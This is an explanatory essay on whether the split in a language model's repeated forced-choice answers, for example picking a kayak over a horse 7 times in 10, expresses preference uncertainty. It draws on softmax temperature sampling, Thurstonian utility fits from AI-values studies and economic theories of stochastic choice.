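# Whether sampling noise in a language model counts as preference uncertainty

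## From repeated answers to a fitted utility function

A language model is a program that continues text, one small piece at a time. Ask it the same either/or question twice and it may give two different answers. Suppose a researcher describes two outcomes, x and y, asks a model which it would prefer, and repeats the identical question in ten fresh conversations. The model picks x in 7 of the 10 runs and y in the other 3. For concreteness, let x be "You receive a kayak" and y "You receive a horse". (The two outcomes come from a real study; the split is imaginary.)

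Since early 2025, researchers have collected thousands of such frequencies, fitted utility functions to them, and sometimes read the result as a description of what the model values. A utility function here is a table that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for the outcomes the chooser prefers. On that reading, 7 out of 10 looks like a mild preference, where the model leans towards the kayak but isn't quite sure. Preference uncertainty means that the chooser itself is unsure which option it prefers. But the remaining 30% might instead come from the way software turns a model's scores into words, from the layout of the question, or from the researcher having stopped at ten runs.

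### Why identical questions get different answers

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, typically tens or hundreds of thousands. Given the text so far, the model computes one raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and machine-learning researchers call these scores logits. A logit can be negative, and the logits don't add up to anything in particular. To get probabilities out of them, the software applies the softmax function:

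$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, a positive number that the user or provider sets. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the results sum to one.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, use a toy vocabulary of four tokens with logits 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At $T = 1$ the top token has a probability of 0.637 and the runner-up 0.202. The top token's probability rises to 0.869 at $T = 0.5$ and falls to 0.453 at $T = 2$, but the ranking of the tokens stays the same. At $T = 1$ dividing the logits by $T$ leaves them unchanged, so the software samples from the distribution that the model learned, as *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) notes. At $T = 0$ the formula is undefined, and software usually takes the top-scoring token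 every time.

The software then generates a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and outputs the token whose share of that interval contains the number. If "A" covers 0 to 0.7 and "B" covers the rest, a draw of 0.41 produces "A" and a draw of 0.83 produces "B". With the same weights (the model's learned parameters), input and numerical conditions, the logits are identical on every run, and only the draw varies. Hydari and Iqbal add that in commercial services, the mix of requests a server handles together can shift the probabilities slightly.

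For a one-letter answer, and ignoring the sliver of probability on tokens other than "A" and "B", only the gap between two logits matters:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_A - z_B)/T}}$$

A gap of 0.85 gives a probability of 0.70 at $T = 1$, 0.85 at $T = 0.5$, and 0.60 at $T = 2$.

All this assumes that the model answers immediately. Many current models also have a reasoning mode, in which they generate many tokens of reasoning before answering (Foster 2026, *Do Language Models Mix?*). Each of those tokens is also sampled, and an early one can change the final letter.

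In pre-training, developers adjust the model's weights until it predicts the next token well across a huge amount of text. In post-training, they adjust the weights further, using example dialogues and human judgements of replies, so that the model answers as the helpful assistant chatbot users talk to.

### From a forced choice to a table of frequencies

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, February 2025) sets out the procedure discussed here. The team, mostly from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, assembled 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world. Their subjects included a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact. The team then presented the descriptions in pairs to 23 models.

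The model is given two options, A and B, described as observations about the state of the world. It is asked which implied state it would prefer and told to reply with only "A" or "B". Researchers call this format a forced choice. A model with no preference still has to pick one, because there is no letter for "neither" or "about the same".

They sampled each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1.0, then swapped the options, so that the kayak moved from A to B, and sampled ten more times. They used the share of the 20 replies that picked the kayak, under either letter, as their estimate of the choice probability for that pair. This assumes that both orders measure the same preference. If 14 of the 20 replies picked the kayak, the pair entered the data set as 0.7.

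Mazeika and colleagues call the size of such a majority "confidence", so a 90/10 split counts as 90% confidence. They define the word only as a frequency, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the model is 90% sure.

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to query twenty times each, so the procedure selects pairs adaptively. Mazeika and colleagues give the settings in the version of their paper presented at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They start with a random set of pairs in which every outcome is compared with two others, and fit a rough utility model to the answers. From the pairs not yet queried, they then select those whose fitted means are close together (the bottom 10% of differences) and whose outcomes have had few comparisons (the bottom 20%). They query a batch of 500, adding random pairs if too few qualify, then refit the model and select the next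 batch.

The main experiments end with 8,965 pairs, about 7% of the total. At 20 replies per pair, that makes about 179,000 replies per model. The selection rule is sensible, because pairs with an obvious answer, such as a kayak and an asteroid impact, add little information. But it also skews the data towards close calls, where the answers tend to split.

### Fitting the utilities

A frequency for each pair isn't yet a number for each outcome. To get from one to the other, Mazeika and colleagues use a random utility model, in which each choice goes to the option with the highest utility but the utilities contain a random part. Theirs is a Thurstonian model, after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who published the idea in 1927. Each outcome has a normally distributed utility with its own mean $\mu$ and its own variance $\sigma^2$. Every time the question comes up, imagine drawing one value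 from the kayak's bell curve and one from the horse's, independently, and picking whichever is larger. The difference between two independent normal draws is itself normal, with mean $\mu_x - \mu_y$ and variance $\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2$. So the chance that the kayak wins is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, i.e. the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point.

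With a mean gap of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.8 for each outcome, the denominator is $\sqrt{0.64 + 0.64} \approx 1.13$, the ratio is about 0.53, and $\Phi(0.53) \approx 0.70$. Many other values give the same 70/30 split. Doubling the gap and both standard deviations leaves the probability unchanged. Keeping the gap at 0.6 but giving the kayak a standard deviation of 0.2 and the horse one of 1.11 also gives 0.70, though it assigns nearly all the randomness to the horse.

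A single pair can't settle which of these is right. Using many pairs helps because each outcome keeps the same mean and variance in every pair that contains it. With 8,965 pairs, the average outcome appears in about 36, and 1,000 parameters (a mean and a variance for each of 500 outcomes) must account for all the pairs. The fitting program adjusts these parameters to bring the predicted probabilities as close as possible to the observed frequencies. The zero point and unit remain a matter of convention.

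This makes the fit testable. Suppose the model also picks the horse over a coffee mug 70% of the time, and every outcome has a standard deviation of 0.8. The kayak's mean is then 1.2 higher than the mug's, and the formula predicts that the model will pick the kayak over the mug in about 86% of runs. If a model's answers followed no common order, they would repeatedly contradict such predictions.

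Mazeika and colleagues test the fit on randomly chosen held-out pairs, and they report that accuracy improves as models become more capable. But they compute accuracy after reducing each probability to a win or loss, so a fit that predicts 0.55 for a pair that actually splits 95/5 counts as correct. High accuracy is therefore good evidence that the fitted means put the outcomes in the right order, but much weaker evidence that the 0.70 or the variances behind it are right.

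The Bradley-Terry model is a close relative that swaps the bell curve for the logistic curve and gives each outcome a single strength $s$:

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_x - s_y)}}$$

A gap of 0.85 in strength again gives a probability of 0.70. This statistical model assumes the same amount of randomness in every comparison instead of giving each outcome its own variance. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* uses this version to rank people, companies and countries by the choices of newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. It converts the strengths into Elo points, the unit of chess ratings, so a 70/30 preference equals a lead of about 147 points. The dashboard also collects answers differently. The language model writes a brief reason before it chooses, and for a given question it replies only once to each ordering of a pair.

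The Bradley-Terry formula is the two-token softmax again with different letters. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that softmax sampling is itself exactly a random utility model, with the logits as utilities and the temperature as the scale of the noise. Still, the two formulas describe different objects. The logits belong to the letters "A" and "B" in one particular prompt, whereas the strengths belong to the kayak and the horse across every prompt in which they appear. (The terminology doesn't help. In economics "logit" names this family of choice models, and in machine learning it names the raw scores.)

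### How much ten answers can tell

Part of the puzzle about 7 out of 10 is unrelated to preference. Ten replies per pair is a realistic number. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) applied the Thurstonian procedure to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with 144 classroom scenarios and queried all 10,296 pairs ten times each, five times in each order, so each choice probability is a count divided by ten.

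If the true choice probability is $p$, the share of x in $n$ independent runs has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For $p = 0.7$ and $n = 10$, this is about 0.145. A model that picks x with probability 0.7 will pick it five or fewer times in ten runs about 15% of the time, and a model that picks x with probability 0.5 will pick it seven or more times about 17% of the time. So 7 out of 10 is not enough on its own to establish that the model favours the kayak.

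The 20 replies per pair in the original study reduce the standard error to about 0.10. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that this is coarse, but they found that more samples had little effect on the fitted utilities. That's plausible, because each mean utility is estimated from dozens of pairs, so the errors partly cancel.

The noise remains in individual pairs, as the paper's control experiment shows. A simulated responder that output "A" or "B" with equal probability had an average "confidence" of 58.7%, although the true figure is 50%. Chance alone explains the excess, because 20 tosses of a fair coin deviate from an even split by about 8.8 percentage points on average.

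Foster wanted to measure choice probabilities, not just rank outcomes, and so collected far more replies for each decision problem: 120 from commercial models and 480 from models run on local hardware. When replies split almost evenly, the 95% margins of error are about 9 and 4.5 percentage points, respectively.

Anyone can inspect the internals of an open-weight model, so a researcher can compute its choice probability from the logits instead of sampling, as Buchanan and Foster do. This removes estimation error, the researcher's ignorance about that probability, but a choice probability of 0.7 is still 0.7. More runs likewise reduce estimation error without changing the 30% chance that the model chooses otherwise, whatever that chance expresses.

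### From a frequency to a value

The inference goes from answer frequencies to a choice probability, then to a fitted utility, and then to a value that the model holds, and each step needs its own justification. Mazeika and colleagues take all three steps, concluding that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense".

Treating 7 out of 10 as a probability of 0.7 requires enough runs, and the result holds only for that prompt at that temperature. Converting 0.7 to a mean gap of 0.6 requires assuming that each outcome has one stable distribution of utility, regardless of which outcome it is compared with or where it appears in the question. Concluding from the mean gap that "this model values kayaks above horses" requires reason to think that the number describes something that belongs to the model and bears on what it does. A good fit to one-letter replies isn't enough to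 show this, but Mazeika and colleagues offer separate evidence for it. Reading the 30% as the model's own doubt also requires the fitted variance to measure specifically how unsettled the model is, but the fitting program uses it to account for inconsistent replies of every kind.

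## What an uneven choice frequency can express

People also give different answers to the same question, and psychologists and economists have argued for about a century over what this means. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, listed several ways a theorist can treat a person who picks a over b and soon afterwards b over a. The theorist can call the inconsistency an error, or say the options weren't really the same, since a dollar now isn't quite the same as a dollar in ten minutes. The theorist can also call the person indifferent, although Davidson and Marschak thought this would make indifference turn up almost everywhere. Another option is to state the theory in terms of probabilities of choice.

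To compare these and later proposals, ignore estimation error and suppose that a person called Ruth picks the kayak over the horse with a probability of exactly 0.70. The example uses a person for now because the theories are about people. At least eight accounts of where her answers come from give this probability. They differ in what they predict when a researcher raises the stakes by actually delivering whatever Ruth picks, improves one option slightly by adding a paddle to the kayak, or repeats the question.

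### Errors and changing tastes

Ruth may have a fixed preference for the kayak and sometimes fail to act on it. If she reads the question properly 40% of the time and otherwise picks at random, she picks the kayak with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70. The other 30% of her choices come only from inattention. Only the researcher is uncertain, because Ruth's slips look just like considered answers. Higher stakes should make Ruth more careful and raise the frequency towards 100%. The paddle should change nothing, since she already prefers the kayak.

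The drift diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, gives a more detailed account of error. Ruth receives a stream of noisy signals about which option is better for her, adds them up, and answers once the total is far enough from zero. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, write the running total as

$$X(t) = X(t-1) + \alpha\,(u(x) - u(y)) + \varepsilon(t)$$

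where $u$ is utility, $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon$ is normally distributed noise with a variance of 1. Ruth picks the kayak when the total reaches a threshold $b$ and the horse when it reaches $-b$. In the continuous-time version, the probability of picking the kayak follows the same logistic curve as before, with $2b\alpha(u(x)-u(y))$ in place of the gap between two logits. If Ruth doubles her threshold because the stakes are higher, a probability of 0.70 rises to about 0.85, just as it does when a user halves a model's temperature.

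Thurstone had something else in mind. For Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, the variation lies in how a person reacts to each item. He called this reaction the "discriminal process", declined to say whether it was psychical, neural, chemical or electrical, and inferred from people's inconsistent judgments that it fluctuates. Its standard deviation, the "discriminal dispersion", is the ancestor of the σ that Mazeika and colleagues fit to each outcome. On this reading Ruth always picks what she likes better at that moment, so there is no mistake for her to correct. Thurstone, in *Three Psychophysical Laws*, makes this explicit: his law uses proportions of similar judgments, and no objective standard exists by which any of them is correct. (He wasn't entirely consistent, as the same article also describes the law as dealing with "errors of judgment".)

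If Ruth's utility fluctuates, she knows what she wants now but may not know what she'll want tomorrow. Higher stakes needn't change her answers. The paddle has a small effect. With the figures from the earlier example, it widens the gap in means from 0.6 to 0.7 and raises the choice probability from 0.70 to 0.73. If the fluctuations come from something like mood, her answers should vary from week to week but not within the same minute.

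Thurstone's full formula also contains a correlation $r$ between the two reactions, which the version for language models leaves out:

$$\mu_x - \mu_y = \Phi^{-1}(P)\,\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 - 2r\sigma_x\sigma_y}$$

He pointed out that a generous mood can raise a person's opinion of both items at once. This matters when Ruth chooses between the kayak and the same kayak with a paddle. If both utilities have a standard deviation of 0.8 and fluctuate independently, and the paddle adds 0.1 to the mean, the model predicts that she will turn down a free paddle about 46% of the time. A correlation close to 1 between the two utilities removes this absurd prediction.

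Another way to avoid it is to let whole rankings vary instead of single utilities. In the procedure of Block and Marschak (1959), in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, a person has a set of rankings in mind and draws one at random for each comparison. Braga makes the same assumption in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, building on Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden's 1995 theory of random preference. Suppose Ruth's draws put the kayak above the horse 70% of the time, and all her rankings put the kayak with a paddle above the kayak without. Her choice probability of 0.70 then comes from a mixture of rankings within one person, and she never turns down a free paddle.

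### Variation that only the researcher sees

It's also possible that Ruth doesn't vary at all. Economists who study choices of college or transport usually observe many people once each, and they know only some of what those people care about. They write a person's utility as

$$U = V + \varepsilon$$

where $V$ depends on the features that the economist has recorded, such as price and income, and $\varepsilon$ stands for everything else that affects the person's choice. Suppose that 70% of people with Ruth's age and income live near water and want the kayak, while the others want the horse. An economist who knows only Ruth's age and income can do no better than predict the kayak with probability 0.70. Ruth lives by a river and would pick it every time.

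Daniel McFadden made this approach standard in the 1970s. In an interview with Elie Tamer, the econometrician Charles Manski recalls that McFadden's original article started from general utility theory, brought in the attributes of the options and then the unobserved variables, and only at the end introduced the distribution that leads to the logistic formula (Tamer (2018), *The ET Interview*). According to Manski, McFadden chose that distribution purely because it made the computation feasible. So in this tradition neither the randomness nor its shape is a claim about what goes on in anyone's head. Manski (1977), in *The structure of random utility models*, added another unknown, which is the set of options the person considered, since someone who picks the horse may never have thought about the kayak.

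Only the researcher is uncertain here, and better records would reduce that uncertainty. Ruth gives the same answer when the stakes rise and when the question is repeated. The paddle changes answers only for people who were already close to switching.

A population of people with different fixed preferences can give the same 0.70, even if the researcher knows each person's preference. If 70 people out of 100 prefer the kayak, a person drawn at random prefers it with probability 0.70, although nobody in the group is unsure. Thurstone extended his law from one observer who makes many comparisons to a group of judges who make each comparison once. He noted that this required a further assumption, safe only if the group wasn't "split in some curious way".

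In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) study how a language model can serve users who disagree with one another. Their central quantity is the probability that a randomly selected user prefers one response to another. They note that the usual way of training models on human feedback assumes that these pooled preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. The same formula can therefore describe either one person whose choices vary or a group of people who disagree with one another but each choose consistently.

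### Ties and the small-improvement test

Ruth may like the kayak and the horse exactly equally. If she has to choose, she says whichever word comes to mind first, and 70% of the time that is "kayak". She isn't uncertain, since she knows that the two are equally good. She is indifferent in the ordinary sense, which allows her to choose in any way, including one that favors the kayak. Davidson and Marschak use the word differently. They call a person "stochastically indifferent" only when the choice probability is exactly one half, so a 70/30 split rules out indifference under their definition.

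Incomparability is easy to mistake for indifference. Two options are incomparable for Ruth if she neither ranks one above the other nor regards them as equally good. Perhaps a kayak and a horse are good in such different ways that she has no rate for trading one kind of good for the other.

Philosophers separate the two with the small-improvement test. Ruth has no preference between the kayak and the horse, but she prefers the kayak with a paddle to the kayak alone. If the kayak and the horse were equally good, the kayak with a paddle would be better than the horse. So the researcher asks her to choose between the kayak with a paddle and the horse. If she still has no preference, the kayak and the horse weren't equally good.

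If the chooser is indifferent, adding the paddle should raise the 70% to 100%, because even a slight advantage breaks a tie. If the options are incomparable, the frequency should barely move. But the test is better at ruling out indifference than at establishing incomparability. A fluctuating utility also produces only a small change, as the rise from 0.70 to 0.73 showed. So does ordinary doubt, because someone who can't tell whether she would enjoy riding more than paddling won't find out by being given a paddle.

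If the options are incomparable, Ruth isn't missing any fact that would rank them. Higher stakes may make her agonise for longer, but they don't give her a reason to pick one over the other. If she chooses again, she may pick differently, or stick with her first answer just to be consistent.

### Doubt and deliberate mixing

Suppose Ruth has never been in a kayak or on a horse and doesn't know which she would like better. She could be unsure about facts (such as whether the river is calm), about her own tastes, or about what is worth wanting. Each time someone asks, she imagines an afternoon of each and picks the one that seems nicer. If kayaking seems nicer 70% of the time, her probability of choosing it is 0.70.

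This reading is the closest to what the word "confidence" suggests, but even here the choice frequency isn't a degree of confidence. Suppose Ruth is 70% sure that the kayak would suit her better, and either mistake would be equally bad. Her best policy is then to pick the kayak every time, which makes her choice frequency 100%. The frequency matches her confidence only if her way of deciding makes it match, for example if she imagines a single afternoon afresh each time she answers.

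An unsure chooser has a reason to think longer or ask for a trial when the stakes rise. A trial could move her choice frequency to 0% as easily as to 100%. If the researcher keeps repeating the question, the chooser's answers should vary until she makes up her mind and then stop varying.

Finally, Ruth may vary her answers on purpose, an idea that Agranov and Ortoleva trace to work by the economist Mark Machina in 1985. They illustrate it with a model by Simone Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, in which a cautious person has several ways of valuing things and judges each plan by whichever of them rates it lowest. In a simplified version, Ruth has two ways of valuing the items:

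- When she thinks about exercise, the kayak is worth $100 to her and the horse nothing.
- When she thinks about company, the kayak is worth $40 and the horse $140.

Ruth's worst-case value is $40 if she is certain to pick the kayak and $0 if she is certain to pick the horse. If she picks the kayak with probability $\lambda$, the plan is worth $100\lambda$ by the first valuation and $140 - 100\lambda$ by the second. The lower of the two is highest where they are equal, at $\lambda = 0.70$, and the plan is then worth $70 by either valuation. Her worst-case value is therefore highest when she picks the kayak 70% of the time.

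If the paddle adds $5 to the kayak's value on both valuations, the two expressions become $105\lambda$ and $140 - 95\lambda$, which are still equal at $\lambda = 0.70$. The best mix stays the same until the improvement reaches $100, when the kayak becomes at least as good as the horse on both valuations. So a person who hedges can pass the small-improvement test for incomparability while their choice frequency stays the same.

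The predictions for the eight readings are as follows.

| Reading of the 0.70 | Who is uncertain | Higher stakes | Kayak comes with a paddle | Same question again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed preference with errors | Researcher, about which answers are slips | Frequency rises towards 100% | Little or no change | Answers vary, less so with care |
| Fluctuating utility | Anyone predicting Ruth's next answer | Little change | Small rise | Answers vary as her mood changes |
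| Partly hidden utility | Researcher | No change | Only people near the border switch | Same answer |
| Population | Anyone guessing whom they will draw | No change | Only people near the border switch | Each person gives the same answer |
| Indifference | Nobody | No change | Jump to about 100% | Answers can vary freely |
| Incomparability | Nobody | No clear change | Little or no change | Answers can vary, or the first one sticks |
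| Ruth's own uncertainty | Ruth | More thought, and a shift either way | Small rise | Answers vary until she makes up her mind |
| Deliberate randomisation | Often Ruth, about how to value the options | Mixing continues | No change over a wide range | Answers vary on purpose, even back to back |

### An experiment with repeated questions

In a 2017 paper in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Agranov and Ortoleva tested which of these readings fits real people by asking them the same questions repeatedly. They gave 80 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles ten questions, each a choice between two lotteries. A simulated roll of a four-sided die decided how many tokens a lottery paid, and 20 tokens were worth a dollar. In six of the questions, one lottery was clearly better. The other four were "hard". One offered a choice between an even chance of 10 or 90 tokens and a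 safer lottery that paid between 32 and 56.

In the first part, each question came up three times in the same form, far apart and without warning, and 90% of the students changed their answer to at least one of them. Later the experimenters asked seven of the questions again, three times in a row, and told the students in advance about the repetition. Even then, 71% changed their answer to at least one question. Nearly all the variation was in the hard questions. When the questions were repeated in a row, between 33% and 48% of students varied their answers to each hard question, compared with at most 6% for each of the others. Only one randomly chosen round from these two parts counted for payment, so the students couldn't collect a mix of winnings by varying their answers.

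If mood or noisy thinking caused the variation, it should have disappeared when the same question came up three times within seconds. It did for 23% of the students, who varied their answers only when the repetitions were far apart. But 61% varied in both conditions, which Agranov and Ortoleva take as a sign of deliberate randomisation. The response times support this interpretation. When a hard question was repeated in a row, the students took a median of seven seconds over the first answer and two seconds over each of the next two, which is about the time needed to move the mouse, so they weren't thinking the problem through again.

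The students mostly agreed with this interpretation. Among the 52 who had varied their answers when a question was repeated in a row and whose explanations two coders classified the same way, 41 said they did it on purpose, six had changed their minds, one was indifferent, and none called it a mistake. One student explained, "some options were not clearly better, would give each a try". When each question appeared again in the first part, students could pay one token to have the computer flip a coin for them, and 29% did so at least once.

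Indifference explains these results poorly. It should occur only when two lotteries are almost exactly equal in value, but closeness in expected value or estimated utility explained little of the difference between hard and easy questions. Agranov and Ortoleva also reject the idea that the students were still discovering their preferences, because most of them were still varying their choices late in the experiment. But the share who did so fell from 90% to 71%, so some students may have been settling their preferences during the experiment.

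Higher stakes made no clear difference, which counts against carelessness as the reason answers varied. With prizes ten times as large, 13 of 26 students (50%) at the California Institute of Technology varied their answers to the question about 10 or 90 tokens, compared with 45% in the main experiment. In two further experiments, 34% of students varied their answers when choosing between payments at different dates, and 42% did so when dividing money among themselves and others.

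The evidence for deliberate randomisation is good but, as Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge, it assumes that a person's momentary tastes stay the same while the same question is asked three times in a row. Their data would also fit a utility that changed randomly with every answer, however quickly the answers came. The questionnaire makes this less likely, but people's explanations of their own choices after the fact aren't always reliable.

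A later experiment comes closer to a small-improvement test. In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2023) gave people lists of questions in which one option stayed fixed, the other changed from row to row, and people could choose to randomise in any row. Most people did so in most of the questions, over ranges of values that Agranov and Ortoleva describe as "very large". Someone who was merely indifferent would have stopped randomising as soon as one option became better. The result does not show whether these people were hedging, as in the kayak example, or found the options incomparable. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022), a survey of such studies, connects the evidence to both kinds of theory.

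These experiments don't carry over directly to a language model that answers in ten fresh conversations. The students knew the question would come back and could spread their answers over the repetitions. The model has no record of the other nine conversations in any of the ten. Any mixing would have to happen within a single answer, which the software's random draw also affects.

### When a probability counts as preference uncertainty

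Many different states of a chooser produce 0.70 on one pair, so we can't infer from the frequency alone that anyone is unsure. The 0.70 counts as preference uncertainty only if a single chooser has the preferences and gives all the answers. A population doesn't meet this condition, because its 70/30 split describes the group rather than any member's preferences.

Preference uncertainty also requires the chooser to be unsure about something, such as which option is better or which it wants. A person whose choices vary only because of slips isn't unsure in this way, and neither is someone who knows that two options are equally good. Incomparable options are a harder case. Ruth may feel torn between the kayak and the horse, but if nothing ranks one above the other, there is no right answer for her to be unsure about.

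For an uneven split to express doubt, reasons or information must also be able to settle the matter. If Ruth doubts whether she would enjoy kayaking, an afternoon on the water should move her choice probability towards 0 or 1, whereas printing the question in a different typeface should do nothing. Her choices should become more consistent as she learns more about the thing she is unsure of, even if she is no more attentive than before. A response to news isn't enough to show doubt, because someone with a settled preference for kayaks will also choose the horse on hearing that the kayak leaks. If Ruth has learned everything relevant and still splits 70/30, the remaining variation must have some other source.

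A fluctuating utility meets the last two conditions only in some cases. If Ruth's liking for horses rises and falls with the weather, her tastes are changing, but she is not uncertain. If it changes because different considerations occur to her on different days, and she would reach a stable view by weighing them all together, the fluctuation is a symptom of uncertainty. Similarly, the Ruth who deliberately randomises 70/30 may well be unsure whether exercise or company should count for more, but the figure of 0.70 came from the dollar values and would have been the same however likely she thought each valuation was to be right.

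### Whether a preference is just a disposition to choose

One might object that these conditions ask too much. On what could be called the bare dispositional view, a preference is nothing more than a tendency to choose one thing over another, and the tendency comes in degrees. Davidson and Marschak's definitions are an early formal version. They say that a is "absolutely preferred" to b if the subject always chooses it, and "stochastically preferred" if the probability is above one half but below one. R. Duncan Luce's 1959 theory of choice also starts from the probabilities. It gives each option a positive strength, and the chance of picking an option is its share of the total, so strengths of 7 and 3 yield 0.70. (With two options this is the Bradley-Terry model, whose $s$ is the logarithm of Luce's strength.)

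The view is attractive because choice probabilities are measurable, and using them doesn't require a theory of what happens inside the chooser. It applies in the same way to people, animals and machines. Thurstone himself didn't claim to have found an inner quantity. He called his psychological scale "at best an artificial construct".

But a single choice probability is a poor measure of how strongly someone prefers something, as Davidson and Marschak saw. In their theory, equal probabilities imply equal differences in utility. Almost everyone will choose six cents over five, and a large sum over nothing, every time. Both probabilities are 1, so the extra cent would have to be worth as much as the large sum. Davidson and Marschak therefore restricted the theory to options that people don't always choose the same way.

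A defender of the dispositional view can reply that a preference consists of many dispositions, such as how Ruth would choose for higher stakes, with a paddle, or after an afternoon on the river. This makes the view much more plausible, but the defender has then given up the claim that a choice frequency of 0.70 on one pair is the preference. The conditions for uncertainty also apply again, because whether the split would narrow with relevant information is itself a fact about dispositions. A dog that hesitates between two bowls, sniffs both, and from then on goes straight to one of them has met that condition without reflecting on its values.

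Even if the bare version of the view is right, and a tendency of 0.70 is a preference of degree 0.70, it doesn't follow that the model is uncertain about what it prefers. The preference would be weaker than one of 0.95, but being weaker doesn't make it uncertain. A coin weighted to land heads 70% of the time has a tendency of the same strength and no uncertainty about anything.

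## Whether temperature sampling reveals anything about preference

In the last step of a language model's answer, software draws a token at random, much like tossing a weighted coin. Economists can describe every such draw as a choice between options whose utilities have a random part. This description is mathematically exact because of how the sampling software works, so it holds whatever the prompt is about.

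### The random utility form of a draw

Suppose the token "A" has a logit of 0.85 and "B" has a logit of 0. A sampler can choose between them without converting the logits into probabilities. It draws a separate random number, or shock, for each token, multiplies each shock by the temperature, adds it to the token's logit, and outputs the token with the larger total. If the shocks are 0.2 for "A" and 0.9 for "B", the totals at a temperature of 1 are 1.05 and 0.90, so the output is "A". At a temperature of 2 they are 1.25 and 1.80, so the same shocks produce "B".

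If the shocks are independent and come from a standard Gumbel distribution, this procedure selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. The Gumbel distribution is bell-shaped with a long right tail, and statisticians use it to model the largest value in a sample. The probability that a standard Gumbel shock falls below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x})$.

To derive the identity, divide every total by $T$, which doesn't change which one is largest. Token $i$ now has the total $z_i/T + g_i$, where $g_i$ is its shock. Suppose this total equals $m$. Token $i$ wins if every other total is below $m$. Multiplying the density of $i$'s total at $m$ by the probabilities that the others fall short gives

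$$e^{z_i/T}\,e^{-m}\exp\left(-S e^{-m}\right), \qquad S = \sum_j e^{z_j/T}$$

Integrating over all values of $m$, with $v = e^{-m}$, gives the chance that $i$ wins:

$$P(i) = \int_0^\infty e^{z_i/T}\, e^{-Sv}\, dv = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{S}$$

This is the softmax formula. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) credits the identity to Luce (1959) and Yellott (1977), among others. Buchanan and Foster applied it to the preferences of language models in July 2026. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024), Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues call a model written this way a "Thurstone discriminal process" and show that only Gumbel shocks reproduce softmax in this setup. Thurstone's normal curve is therefore a close approximation to what the sampler does.

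The random utility form is not evidence of values, because any set of logits fits it. Suppose a prompt tells a language model to toss a coin and report "H" or "T", and the logit for "H" is 0.85 higher. The model will report heads 70% of the time. Its answers fit a random utility model in which heads has the higher utility, but that doesn't show that the language model wants the coin to land heads.

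Consistency within a single prompt also isn't evidence of a value system. Buchanan and Foster point out that each token has one logit, so the ranking of tokens within a prompt can't contain a cycle. A cycle, or any other failure to have stable preferences, could only appear across separate prompts. Evidence for a value system therefore has to come from how the logits for "A" and "B" change when researchers assign different outcomes to the letters.

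The identity also does not show that anything like a momentary liking for kayaks rises and falls. Ordinary sampling software draws one number between 0 and 1, not a shock for each token. Ravfogel and colleagues note that there are several ways to sample from a softmax distribution, all with the same probabilities. No record of choices can distinguish them. Thurstone's fluctuating reactions were supposed to occur in a person, but here they are a convenient way to describe a random number generator.

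### Temperature as a unit of measurement

Temperature multiplies all the shocks by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ranking of the options when the answer is one token. The table starts from the earlier logit gap of 0.85 and shows what a researcher would find by fitting a Thurstonian model to the resulting frequency. The third column gives the fitted standard deviations when the gap between the kayak's and the horse's mean utility is fixed at 0.6, and the fourth gives the fitted gap when both standard deviations are fixed at 0.8.

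| Temperature | Probability of the kayak | Standard deviation of each outcome, if the mean gap is 0.6 | Mean gap, if each standard deviation is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | Approaches 1 | Approaches 0 | Grows without limit |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 1.60 | 0.30 |

A researcher who holds the means fixed would report that the model's preferences are about twice as uncertain at a temperature of 2 as at 1, while one who holds the standard deviations fixed would report that they are half as strong. Both descriptions fit the same answers, and the network is the same at every temperature.

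More data can't decide between them. Multiply every mean and every standard deviation in the Thurstonian model by the same positive number $c$:

$$\Phi\left(\frac{c\mu_x - c\mu_y}{\sqrt{c^2\sigma_x^2 + c^2\sigma_y^2}}\right) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

The factor cancels for all 124,750 pairs at once. Comparing many pairs can show that the horse's utility varies more than the kayak's, but the overall size of the variation is meaningful only relative to the spread of the means, and that ratio depends on the temperature.

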